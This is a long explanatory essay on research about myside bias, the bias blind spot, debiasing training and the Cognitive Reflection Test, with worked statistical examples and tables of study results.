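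In the first study, 141 Democrats and 133 Republicans judged whether 80 news headlines were true or false. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and half of each kind favoured the Democrats. In the second, 122 people who supported COVID-19 vaccines and 100 who opposed them judged statements about the vaccines in the same way.

Hubeny and colleagues distinguish three reasons someone might accept a false headline. The person may be bad at telling true headlines from false ones (low truth sensitivity), believe most of what they read (a low acceptance threshold), or believe whatever suits their side (myside bias). To separate these, the researchers used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes.

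The calculation uses two proportions. H is the share of true headlines that a person accepts as true, and F is the share of false headlines that they accept as true. Truth sensitivity, written d′, and the acceptance threshold, written c, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 80 per cent becomes 0.84 and 20 per cent becomes −0.84. A high c means the person rejects many headlines. The myside score is c for headlines that go against the person's views minus c for headlines that agree with them.

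Suppose that a Democrat gives the following answers.

| Headlines | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Democrat | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Pro-Republican | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

She tells true headlines from false ones equally well on both sides, but she accepts pro-Democrat headlines much more easily. Her myside score is 0.42 − (−0.42) = 0.84, which is typical, since the averages were 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines.

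All three scores helped predict which false statements people believed, but only truth sensitivity was related in both studies to the traits associated with careful thinking. It correlated with cognitive reflection at 0.30 for politics and 0.32 for vaccines, and with actively open-minded thinking (AOT) at 0.28 and 0.37. Myside bias correlated with cognitive reflection at 0.11 for politics and −0.12 for vaccines, neither statistically significant, and with AOT at 0.13 and −0.12. The 0.13 was significant, but it meant that more open-minded people were slightly more biased, and it largely disappeared once Hubeny and colleagues took party into account.

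None of the 15 traits reliably predicted myside bias across both studies, although the researchers had expected 10 of them to. For example, they expected people with high self-esteem to have less need to defend their views, and narcissists to be more confident in theirs. Conspiracy-minded people showed more bias about vaccines (a correlation of 0.26), but this was because they were more likely to oppose vaccines. Among people with the same attitude to vaccines, the correlation was close to zero.

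Noise in the myside scores can't fully explain these results, because people's scores were fairly consistent across headlines (reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.70). But the samples were too small to rule out a weak effect. With 222 people, an observed correlation of −0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to just above zero. Hubeny and colleagues also didn't give an intelligence test, so their evidence on ability is indirect.

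### A study in which some traits helped

Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, did find traits associated with less myside bias. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). There were five arguments on each side of five topics: cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One was that the world shouldn't use more nuclear power because splitting atoms is unnatural.

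Participants rated fallacious arguments for their own side higher (2.63 on average) than fallacious arguments against it (1.98). Marin and colleagues then combined four measures into a score for "cognitive sophistication": cognitive reflection, actively open-minded thinking, scientific reasoning and a low reliance on intuition. More sophisticated people gave lower ratings to fallacies on their own side (an average correlation of −0.39) but only slightly lower ratings to those on the other side (−0.11), so the gap between the two was smaller for them.

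Scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection mainly helped people spot bad arguments on their own side, which reduced the bias, whereas AOT lowered people's ratings of fallacies on both sides about equally. Suppose an open-minded person gives 2.4 to fallacies on her own side and 1.8 to those on the other side, while a less open-minded person gives 2.8 and 2.2. The open-minded person is better at recognising bad arguments, but both people show the same gap of 0.6. This may explain much of the puzzle about AOT, and it matches Hubeny and colleagues' finding that open-minded people are better at telling true from false but no less inclined to favour their own side.

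The study is weaker evidence for the other two traits, because every argument in the analysis was a fallacy. People already rated the other side's fallacies close to the minimum of 1, so anyone who became better at spotting fallacies had little room to lower those ratings further. Someone who recognised all 50 fallacies would rate each one a 1 and show no bias, even if they were very partisan about good arguments. Part of the apparent fall in myside bias may therefore be an improvement in accuracy, which Hubeny and colleagues' method keeps separate from bias.

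The instructions may also have mattered. Marin and colleagues told participants to do their best to be objective and consider only the quality of the justifications. Hubeny and colleagues asked participants only whether, to the best of their knowledge, each claim was true. Careful thinkers were less biased only in the study that warned them to be objective. This fits Stanovich's explanation and suggests that a warning can help even when convictions are involved. But the studies differ in many other ways, and Marin and colleagues didn't measure intelligence either. They accept that without such cues, the traits of careful thinkers might even increase biased reasoning.

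Knowledge of the topic may also reduce myside bias. Ban and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 57 Chinese college students as they read arguments for and against genetically modified food. The students spent more time on the side they already agreed with and afterwards wrote more arguments for it. Those who knew more about the subject, or better understood how scientific claims are justified, showed less bias on both measures. The study was small, and the arguments for genetically modified food were always on the left of the page, so reading habits may have affected the viewing times.

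### When using a prior belief is rational

All of these studies count it as bias when people treat the two sides differently. Many philosophers and psychologists object that a rational person should use what they already believe to judge new evidence. If a thermometer reads 45 °C for a cheerful, healthy-looking child, a sensible parent doubts the thermometer. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief from evidence, justifies using prior beliefs this way whenever the evidence may be unreliable.

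Suppose Anna thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a reading programme works, and Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. They hear of a new study of the programme, and both think it is 80 per cent likely to be sound. In this simplified example, a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. The study finds that the programme doesn't work.

Anna can imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 900 of them the programme works, so only an unsound study can report that it doesn't. Of those 900 studies, 180 are unsound, and half of the 180, or 90, report that the programme doesn't work. In the other 100 situations it doesn't work, and 80 sound studies and 10 unsound ones report this. Anna should therefore expect 180 negative reports, 80 of them from sound studies. The chance that this study is sound has fallen to 80 in 180, or 44 per cent. The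 programme works in 90 of the 180 situations, so her confidence that it works should fall to 50 per cent.

For Ben the numbers are reversed. He should expect 820 negative reports, 720 of them from sound studies, and the programme works in only 10 of the 820.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the programme works, before the study | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the study is sound, before seeing its result | 80% | 80% |
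| Chance that the study is sound, after seeing its result | 44% | 88% |
| Belief that the programme works, after the study | 50% | 1% |

If a researcher asked Anna and Ben to rate the study, Anna would rate it much lower. They would look just like the people who criticised unwelcome experiments more harshly, yet neither has made a mistake. Anna took the evidence into account and lowered her confidence from 90 to 50 per cent. She would be irrational if she dismissed the study and stayed at 90 per cent, but a researcher who collected only ratings couldn't detect this. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) therefore stress the importance of comparing people with a model of optimal reasoning.

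The same problem affects claims that numeracy increases political polarization. *Analytic Thinking and Political Belief Updating* (2020) argues that experiments in which sophisticated people seem to process political information with more bias tend to focus on political identity and neglect people's more specific prior beliefs.

Stanovich accepts much of this objection. In his Quillette essay he writes that it is "shockingly hard to show that, for an individual, it is a thinking error". He argues in *The Bias That Divides Us* (2021) that whether myside bias is rational depends on where the prior belief comes from. It is rational to judge new evidence by a belief that rests on evidence, but not by a conviction one merely wants to be true.

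Stanovich gives the example of a psychology professor who knows the evidence that intelligence is substantially heritable but wishes it weren't. When a new study appears, she is justified in using the known evidence to judge how credible it is. If she judges it as though heritability were zero, she is using a wish in place of a prior belief. Stanovich thinks that when people do this, a society can't come to agree even on matters of fact. The study that Anna and Ben read moved them from 80 percentage points apart to 49, but it might not have brought them any closer if both had treated their opinions as convictions.

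According to Levy's *Is Myside Bias Irrational?* (2021), Stanovich recommends starting from a prior of 0.5 when myside bias is irrational. If Anna and Ben both did this, each would still think the study 80 per cent likely to be sound after seeing its result, and each would put the chance that the programme works at 10 per cent. Their opinions would no longer affect how they rated the study. But if Anna's 90 per cent came from ten good earlier trials, she would be ignoring the evidence from those trials. Levy, who calls myside bias a "supposed bias", also considers the advice hard to follow. People would first have to recognise which of their beliefs are convictions, and Stanovich himself thinks that people usually believe they reached their convictions by reasoning.

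Stanovich's distinction is reasonable, but most of the experiments can't apply it, because they record what participants believe, not why. Marin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what their participants already knew. In the car experiment, an American who doubted that Ford Explorers were so deadly may have been loyal to an American car or known several families who drove one safely for years. The Democrats in Hubeny and colleagues' study may have accepted pro-Democrat headlines more easily because such headlines were more often true in their experience. These participants had no way of knowing that exactly half of the headlines on each side were false.

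This affects how to interpret the lack of correlation between myside bias and intelligence. If most myside bias is wishful thinking, intelligent people are failing at something they should do well. If much of it is a sensible use of prior knowledge, there is less reason to expect it to decrease with intelligence, and a correlation of zero is not evidence that intelligent people reason badly. Stanovich and Toplak now say it is unclear whether most myside thinking is an error, so it is a less certain example of irrationality in intelligent people than the early studies suggested.

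## The bias blind spot and training people against bias

The bias blind spot is the tendency to judge oneself less prone to biases than other people are. For example, someone who marks an essay generously because she agrees with it seldom notices, although she may well suspect another marker of doing the same. People with high intelligence test scores don't reliably escape the blind spot, and in some studies theirs are slightly larger than average. Training seems to reduce it, as well as several other biases, and much of the improvement lasts two or three months.

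### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure the bias blind spot by describing a bias and asking people how much it affects them and how much it affects others. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a scale with 14 such descriptions. One describes a tendency, reported by psychologists, for some people to judge attractive people too favorably. Participants rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much") how much they show this tendency, and then how much the average American does. The descriptions mostly avoid words such as "bias" and "error", which might make people defensive.

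The score is the average, over all the items, of this difference:

rating of the average American − rating of oneself

Someone who gives the average American a 6 and herself a 4 scores 2 on that item. Across 661 people, the average score was 1.48, and participants rated the average American as more susceptible than themselves to all 14 biases. Scores were stable. When 83 people retook the test eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80.

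A person with a positive score may be right, since some people really are less biased than average. Suppose three people show a bias to degrees of 3, 4 and 5. If all three judge themselves and the average of 4 correctly, their scores will be 1, 0 and −1, which average zero. An average score of 1.48 therefore means that many people in the group are wrong, as long as they are roughly as biased as the Americans they compare themselves with, though it doesn't show which ones.

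Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross first demonstrated the bias blind spot in 2002. Their participants rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments in three preregistered studies with 969 participants. According to the British Psychological Society, this was reportedly the first direct replication of the 2002 paper, which had been cited nearly 1,000 times.

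The main result replicated well, with people rating their own susceptibility to bias one standard deviation below that of others. However, they also rated their ordinary shortcomings about a third of a standard deviation below those of others, a difference that Pronin and her colleagues had not found. FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this study's outcome as "mixed". The second finding suggests that part of the blind spot is a general habit of thinking well of oneself, though the gap for biases was much larger.

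### Do intelligent people have larger blind spots?

Pronin studied mostly social biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked about the classic biases of judgement, such as anchoring and base-rate neglect. Their participants rated themselves and the average person, or the average student at their university, and showed a blind spot for every bias. The size of the blind spots correlated positively with self-reported SAT scores, cognitive reflection, need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking (AOT), so the people one would expect to reason best had somewhat larger blind spots.

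West and his colleagues state twice that most biases are negatively correlated with cognitive ability, meaning that people with higher ability tend to show less of them, and present the blind spot as an exception. The positive correlation they found concerns how people rate themselves relative to others, not how often they fall for anchoring or neglect a base rate. Jonah Lehrer reported the study in the New Yorker under the headline "Why smart people are stupid", and many readers concluded that intelligent people are more biased. *The new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that the paper doesn't claim this.

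Even this correlation didn't appear in every study. Among the 248 people who gave Scopelliti and colleagues their SAT scores, the size of the blind spot had a correlation of 0.10 with verbal scores, which wasn't significant, and −0.13 with mathematics scores. In a separate sample of 101 people, those who did better on a test of cognitive reflection had smaller blind spots (−0.23), the opposite of what West and his colleagues had found. The results may differ because Scopelliti and colleagues asked about social biases, while West and his colleagues asked about cognitive ones. Another possible reason is that both teams relied on self-reported SAT scores, which people who underestimate their own biases might also exaggerate.

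Mandel, Collins and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022). They gave American and Canadian adults a short reasoning test instead of asking for SAT scores. Their first experiment used Scopelliti's 14 social biases, with each participant rating half of them, and the second used two social and four cognitive biases. Blind spot size correlated with ability at 0.20 in both experiments, so the type of bias can't explain why Scopelliti and colleagues found no positive link.

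A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) also had slightly larger blind spots (correlations of 0.16 and 0.19). Ability and AOT each helped predict the blind spot after Mandel and colleagues controlled for the other.

The two identical correlations hide a difference, which appears only when one looks separately at the two ratings that make up the score.

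| Correlation of ability with | Experiment 1 (653 people) | Experiment 2 (404 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rating of one's own bias | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Rating of other people's bias | −0.02 | 0.20 |

In the first experiment, more intelligent participants rated themselves as less biased than less intelligent participants did, but the two groups rated other people about the same. In the second, more intelligent participants rated their own bias no lower, but rated other people as more biased. Mandel and colleagues had changed several things between the experiments. In the second, participants completed six bias tasks before giving any ratings, and they rated themselves and others at separate points in the session. It isn't clear which change mattered. The claim that intelligent people have an inflated view of themselves fits at most the first experiment.

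### Whether abler people are right about themselves

If abler people are actually less biased, they should have higher blind-spot scores. Suppose Priya and Sam each rate the average person's susceptibility to anchoring as 5 and their own as 3. Both get a blind-spot score of 2, the difference between the ratings. If hearing an arbitrary number shifts Priya's estimates less than most people's, she has described herself correctly. If it shifts Sam's as much as anyone's, he has a real blind spot. A positive correlation between ability and blind-spot scores could therefore mean that abler people underestimate their own bias more, or that more of them are correct in rating themselves less biased than average.

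West and his colleagues also measured the biases themselves and found that people with smaller blind spots were generally no less biased on the tasks. Admitting to anchoring therefore does not protect someone from it. The abler participants were generally no less biased on these tasks either, so the evidence gives little support to their stronger belief that they are less biased than other people.

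Mandel and colleagues repeated the test in their second experiment. Abler people showed smaller biases on three of the six tasks (anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias), and ability made no significant difference on the other three. Abler people were not significantly more biased on any task, which is direct evidence against the popular reading of the 2012 study. The anchoring result is a little surprising, because each participant saw only one version of each task, and Stanovich and West had found no link between anchoring and ability under such conditions. The participants were adults whose ability varied more than in a university class, which may have made a weak relationship easier to detect.

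If people with large blind spots were right that they were less biased, those with a larger blind spot for a particular bias, such as outcome bias, should show less of that bias. This was true only of the halo effect, the tendency to think too well of attractive people. With six tests, at least one such result would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. More able people's smaller biases also didn't explain their larger blind spots. Mandel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people show a blind spot because they really are less biased.

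This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Each participant saw only one version of a task, so Mandel and colleagues had to estimate each person's bias from the distance between their single answer and the average answer of the group that saw the other version. But a person's rating of a surgeon's decision, for example, also depends on how harshly they judge decisions in general. This much noise could easily hide a real link between being less biased and claiming to be less biased. A more telling result is that more able participants did not rate their own bias any lower, although they were less biased on half of the tasks. If they had known that they were less biased than average, they would presumably have said so.

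### Introspection and the wording of the question

Pronin's own explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. A manager who has just promoted a friend can search her memory for favouritism, but she will probably find only thoughts about his sales figures, even if she was biased, because biases mostly operate outside awareness. Her colleagues can't see her thoughts, so they judge her by the fact that she promoted a friend. Scopelliti and colleagues add that naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is, leads the manager to trust the result of her search.

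In an earlier experiment by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel and colleagues didn't find this reversal. Their participants reported relying more on how people generally behave in both cases, though the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. Those who relied relatively more on introspection when judging themselves had slightly larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.11 and was no longer significant after controlling for ability and AOT. This is weak support for the theory, although the evidence comes from people's reports of how they reached their judgements, which the theory itself implies are unreliable.

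Mandel and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the wording of the task produces much of the effect. Participants read that psychologists have found a tendency in people generally. When they are then asked how much the average respondent shows this tendency, they can reasonably repeat what they have just read. They have read nothing about themselves in particular, so their ratings of themselves are free to vary.

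Two of their predictions came true. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, but only 50 per cent gave themselves one. In the second, the figures were 78 and 62 per cent. For every bias, participants' ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others.

Neither result is strong evidence, however. If people think others are more biased than themselves, for any reason, more of their ratings of others will fall above the midpoint. Self-ratings should also vary more than ratings of the average person, even if everyone answers perfectly, because people differ from one another but are all rating the same average. A better test would remove the statement that people show the bias and see whether the gap shrinks.

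Mandel and colleagues note that in Pronin's first study, people gave one of their parents much the same ratings as themselves, and rated the parent as less biased on the one item where the ratings clearly differed. This fits their explanation, since a claim about people in general doesn't settle what one's mother is like, though most people also judge their parents kindly. Another comparison points the other way. Scopelliti and colleagues found an average gap of 1.48 points, while Mandel and colleagues found only 0.53 with the same 14 descriptions when they asked about "the average survey respondent" instead of the average American. The descriptions can't account for that difference, so either the samples differed or people's opinion of the comparison group matters a good deal.

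Scopelliti and colleagues report that people with large blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice. They were also more likely to rate themselves above average at easy tasks and below average at difficult ones. We wouldn't expect these links if the blind spot were only an effect of wording. Vanity can't explain the below-average ratings. A person who finds juggling hard and concludes that she must be worse at it than most people has forgotten that most people find it hard too. This is closer to naive realism, because with both easy and difficult tasks she takes her own experience at face value and doesn't consider how the task seems to others.

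Scopelliti and colleagues also found that people with large blind spots benefited less from training against a different bias. In a Carnegie Mellon University release, Scopelliti says such people "are less likely to learn from training" designed to reduce bias in their judgements. Since the blind spot is at most weakly related to ability, a high test score is a poor guide to who will fail to learn from such training.

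### A game and a video

Early attempts to train people out of their biases had mostly disappointing results, and many researchers turned to changing how decisions are presented instead. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of fuel economy. Most people think that replacing a car that does 34 miles per gallon with one that does 50 saves more fuel than going from 16 to 20. The first change cuts fuel use from 2.9 to 2.0 gallons per 100 miles, and the second cuts it from 6.3 to 5.0, so the second saves more. Labeling cars in gallons per 100 miles makes the answer obvious. But the label helps only with that one decision, whereas a trained person might apply the skill to others.

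Morewedge and colleagues tested this hope in two experiments funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which sponsors research for American intelligence agencies. They recruited people in Pittsburgh, and 243 completed the laboratory session in the first experiment and 238 in the second. Each person had one training session, either a 30-minute video or a computer game that took about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed actors committing them and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations.

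In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and has to decide what to believe on limited evidence. At the end of each level, experts explain the biases and the player estimates how biased she has been. She then finds out how biased her decisions were and does practice problems with immediate feedback. The second game works similarly and covers three other biases.

Participants took tests of the three biases before the training, straight after it, and again online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. Morewedge and colleagues report each improvement as an effect size, d, which here is the average fall in bias divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.98 means that about 84 per cent of people became less biased, and a d of 0.49 that about 69 per cent did.

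| Bias | Game, straight after | Game, follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

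The fundamental attribution error is explaining people's behavior by their character when their circumstances caused it. Social projection is assuming that others share one's feelings and values. Representativeness here means judging how likely something is by how typical it looks.

These are large effects for an hour of training, but they probably overstate how much the training helped. Everyone received either the game or the video, so there was no untrained group to show how much people improve just by taking similar tests again. About a fifth of the participants also dropped out before the follow-up, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because Morewedge and colleagues assigned people to them at random. The game did clearly better on all three biases in the first experiment, but the two did equally well on anchoring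 in the second.

The blind-spot result needs particular caution because people rate their own bias on that test, whereas on the others they solve problems or judge situations. A player who has just seen her own errors scored knows what a modest person would answer. Her new answer may well be more accurate, but it doesn't show that she has become less biased. In West's and Mandel's experiments, people with small blind spots were generally no better at the tasks.

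### Knowing about a bias and avoiding it

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. In the first experiment, the video group and the game group both started at about 35 out of 100. The video raised the score to 69 and the game to only 59, yet the game reduced bias far more (an overall effect of 1.68 against 0.69), so people who can recognise a bias evidently don't always avoid it. Eight weeks later the two groups had about the same knowledge, but those who had played the game were still less biased.

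This fits Stanovich's account, in which people must both know a rule and notice when to use it. The video taught people about the biases, while the game also gave them practice at spotting them in themselves. But the game also lasted twice as long and taught some rules of logic and statistics that the video left out. Morewedge and colleagues think that feedback and practice account for the difference, but they accept that their experiments can't prove it.

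An hour of play is very unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent, although Morewedge and colleagues didn't test for this. People can therefore become less biased without any gain in general ability. It is harder to say whether they acquired a general disposition to question their first answers or just learned three specific tricks. A general disposition should also reduce biases that the training didn't cover, but each experiment tested only the three biases it taught, so neither can settle the question.

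### How far training carries over

The one test of transfer within a bias measured six forms of confirmation bias, three of which the game covered. Straight after playing, people had improved about equally on the forms they had practised (0.78) and those they hadn't (0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the practised forms and 0.65 on the others. After adjusting for scores before the training, Morewedge and colleagues found a small advantage for the practised forms straight after playing and no significant difference at eight weeks.

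They conclude that the training generalised to new kinds of problem. It is encouraging that people didn't just memorise the solutions, but odd that their performance held up better on the forms they hadn't been taught. Familiarity with the tests could have produced some of the gain on those forms, and without an untrained group there is no way to tell how much.

The follow-up also gave people who remembered the game a strong hint to watch for bias. They opened a personal link from the researchers who had trained them and answered the same kinds of question as before. In everyday life, a person who reads only the reports that support her theory gets no such hint, and Stanovich expects most people to fail at the step of noticing the problem.

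Earlier research on whether training reduces bias has had mixed results. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that courses in statistics, and graduate training in psychology and medicine, make people more likely to use statistical reasoning on everyday problems. But weather forecasters, who estimate the chance of rain very accurately, are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, prefer different treatments depending on whether researchers describe the same results as survival rates or death rates. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent as other academics when they judge similar moral dilemmas.

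These specialists are capable, and most could explain the relevant rule. Morewedge and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of recognising a familiar structure in an unfamiliar problem. A forecaster predicts rain every day and soon finds out whether she was right, but a quiz question about the length of the Nile doesn't look like a forecast, so she may not think to ask how often she is right when she feels this sure.

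## Cognitive reflection as disposition or ability

Cognitive reflection means resisting a tempting wrong answer, and it seems to depend on a habit of checking first guesses. Psychologists measure it with a test that most people finish in under two minutes. If the test measures what people are inclined to do rather than what they are able to do, it captures something that intelligence tests miss. But several teams have argued that it mostly measures ability.

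### The bat-and-ball problem

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive reflection and decision making*, introduced the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents.

If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so:

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

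x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

The wrong answer comes to mind because $1.10 splits neatly into $1 and 10 cents. Anyone who reads "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1" only has to subtract $1 from the total to get 10 cents. For any total T and difference D, the cheaper item costs (T − D)/2, and the tempting answer, T − D, is twice that. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) used a version in which a drill and a hammer cost $330 together and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Only 26 per cent of people gave the right price for the hammer, $15, and 67 per cent said $30.

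The other two original questions also have tempting wrong answers. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, although 100 minutes sounds right. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47, not day 24.

Frederick described what the CRT measures as an "ability or disposition", and called it one type of cognitive ability. It may measure a thinking disposition, part of Stanovich's reflective mind, because the questions need only school mathematics and anyone who doubts the 10-cent answer can check it in seconds. On this reading, people who fail could have succeeded but didn't stop to think. The test would then also have an advantage over questionnaires, because it records whether people check their answers instead of asking them whether they usually do.

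### What the test predicts beyond intelligence

The main evidence for the dispositional reading comes from a 2011 study by Toplak, West and Stanovich. They tested 346 students at a large university, most of them in their first year. The students solved an average of 0.7 of the three CRT questions; 56 per cent solved none, and 7 per cent solved all three.

The students also attempted 15 heuristics-and-biases problems, including ones on framing, sunk cost and the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely). Toplak and her colleagues scored each problem as right or wrong, and the average score was 6.9. They got an overall measure of rational thinking by combining this score with one from five logic problems, most of them designed to show belief bias.

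They then compared the CRT with three other kinds of predictor. They measured intelligence with a vocabulary test and a test of visual patterns. Three tasks measured executive functions, the processes people use to control their thinking, such as holding back a habitual response. Questionnaires measured actively open-minded thinking (AOT), superstition and concern for future consequences.

Intelligence explained 17.3 per cent of the variance in rational thinking. Executive functions added 5.6 points and the questionnaires another 2.1. The CRT then added 11.2 points, a large contribution for three questions. When Toplak and her colleagues entered intelligence last, it added only 4.2 points. For the 15 heuristics-and-biases problems alone, the CRT's unique contribution was 8.0 points.

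They concluded that the CRT measures miserly processing, the tendency to save effort by accepting the first answer that comes to mind. However, another analysis in the same study fits this conclusion less well. In it, they divided the explained variance according to which measures shared it, this time counting working memory as part of ability.

| Source of the explained variance | Share of variance in rational thinking |
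|---|---|
| CRT alone | 10.8% |
| Ability alone | 7.4% |
| Questionnaires alone | 1.6% |
| Shared by CRT and ability | 10.2% |
| Shared by CRT and questionnaires | 0.5% |
| Shared by ability and questionnaires | 2.8% |
| Shared by all three | 2.3% |

The CRT accounts for 23.8 per cent in all, of which it shares 12.5 points with ability and only 2.8 with the questionnaires. We would expect more overlap with the questionnaires if both measured a disposition to think carefully. Someone who thinks they do can reply that people are poor judges of how carefully they think. *The Role of Dispositional Intuitive versus Deliberative Thinking in Classic Heuristics* reports a similar pattern in two studies, with 1,071 and 480 participants. Cognitive reflection was the most consistent predictor of performance on bias tasks, while self-reported thinking style predicted little or nothing.

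The remaining 10.8 points, which the CRT shares with neither, could reflect a disposition that the questionnaires missed. They could also reflect ability, because researchers can control only for the ability their tests measure.

Suppose the CRT and another test measure the same ability, each test correlates with that ability at 0.8, and the ability correlates with rational thinking at 0.6. Each test will then correlate with rational thinking at 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) and with the other test at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). The other test alone explains 23 per cent of the variance in rational thinking, and the two together explain 28 per cent. The CRT adds 5 percentage points even though it measures nothing new, because two noisy measurements estimate an ability more accurately than one.

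Noise of this size would explain about half of the 10.8 points. Numerical ability could explain some of the rest. Toplak and her colleagues measured intelligence with tests of words and patterns, but the CRT and many of the 15 problems involve numbers or probabilities. Someone who is better with numbers than with words would probably do better on the CRT and those problems than their intelligence score would predict.

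### Are the questions just mathematics?

Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, tested whether CRT questions differ from ordinary mathematics problems. They gave 252 online workers six CRT questions mixed with 18 problems from a graduate admissions test's question bank. Six of the 18 had a "fast lure", a wrong answer that comes quickly. They chose these six because earlier test-takers had answered them at least 10 seconds faster when they were wrong than when they were right. On the other 12, wrong answers had taken longer than right ones.

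One CRT question and one mathematics problem turned out not to have the expected lure. On the rest, the lure accounted for 57 per cent of errors on the CRT questions and 59 per cent of errors on the mathematics problems, so tempting wrong answers are not unique to the CRT.

Attali and Bar-Hillel then tested whether one ability or two better explained which problems each person solved. If the CRT measures something extra, some people should be good at ordinary problems but poor at CRT questions, and the estimated correlation between the two abilities should be well below 1. After allowing for measurement error, the correlation was 0.90, and it was 0.92 in a second study of 1,286 people preparing for the admissions test. A model with two abilities fitted the data significantly better, but the improvement was so small that Attali and Bar-Hillel preferred the model with one.

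The participants also did 13 of the reasoning problems that Toplak and her colleagues had used, and made choices about risk and about waiting for money. Questions that better separated strong solvers from weak ones in general also predicted these results better, and the popularity of a question's lure made no difference. In the first study, the five CRT questions that worked as intended predicted the results as well as the five best problems without a lure (both correlations were 0.52). In the second study, the correlations were 0.54 for the CRT and 0.48 for the mathematics, a difference that wasn't quite significant (p = 0.07).

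These comparisons slightly favoured the mathematics, because Attali and Bar-Hillel picked the best five problems from a larger set but had no such choice of CRT questions. Still, the result shows that much of what Toplak and her colleagues attributed to reflection could be mathematical skill. *Mathematical anxiety is linked to reduced cognitive reflection* reports that people's scores are related to their anxiety about mathematics as well as their ability. An anxious person might write 10 cents to get the question over with, but be careful on a test without numbers.

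### A joint test by both sides

Attali and Bar-Hillel later joined Frederick, Andrew Meyer and Daniel Kahneman in an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers on opposite sides of a dispute design together. They gave 4,407 people eight CRT questions, then eight questions of comparable difficulty but without strong lures from the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Exam. They compared how well each test predicted four outcomes.

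The numeracy outcome consisted of simple arithmetic. The belief score was higher for people who accepted evolution and rejected religion, paranormal claims and profound-sounding nonsense. The preference score came from choices about risk and delay, such as taking a smaller reward now or a larger one later. The reflection score came from eight questions that have tempting wrong answers but need little or no mathematics.

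The table shows how much each outcome rises, in standard deviations, when one test score rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

| Outcome | CRT | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Beliefs | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Preferences | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Reflection without mathematics | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The mathematics test predicted numeracy better than the CRT did, but the CRT better predicted everything else. When Meyer and colleagues corrected the mathematics scores for measurement error and left the CRT scores uncorrected, the CRT still added to the prediction of beliefs, preferences and reflection. All five researchers concluded that the CRT is more than a mathematics test, though two of them had argued the opposite four years earlier.

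With measurement error removed, the two tests correlated at 0.88 in the new study, only slightly below the 0.90 that Attali and Bar-Hillel had thought too high to separate two abilities. The new study differed mainly in its much larger sample and its choice of outcomes. In 2020 Attali and Bar-Hillel had used reasoning tasks that may need the same abilities as mathematics, and they had suggested that other outcomes, such as religious scepticism, might give a different result. They had also wondered whether mixing CRT questions with ordinary problems made people treat them all as mathematics. In the new study, participants took the CRT first and by itself.

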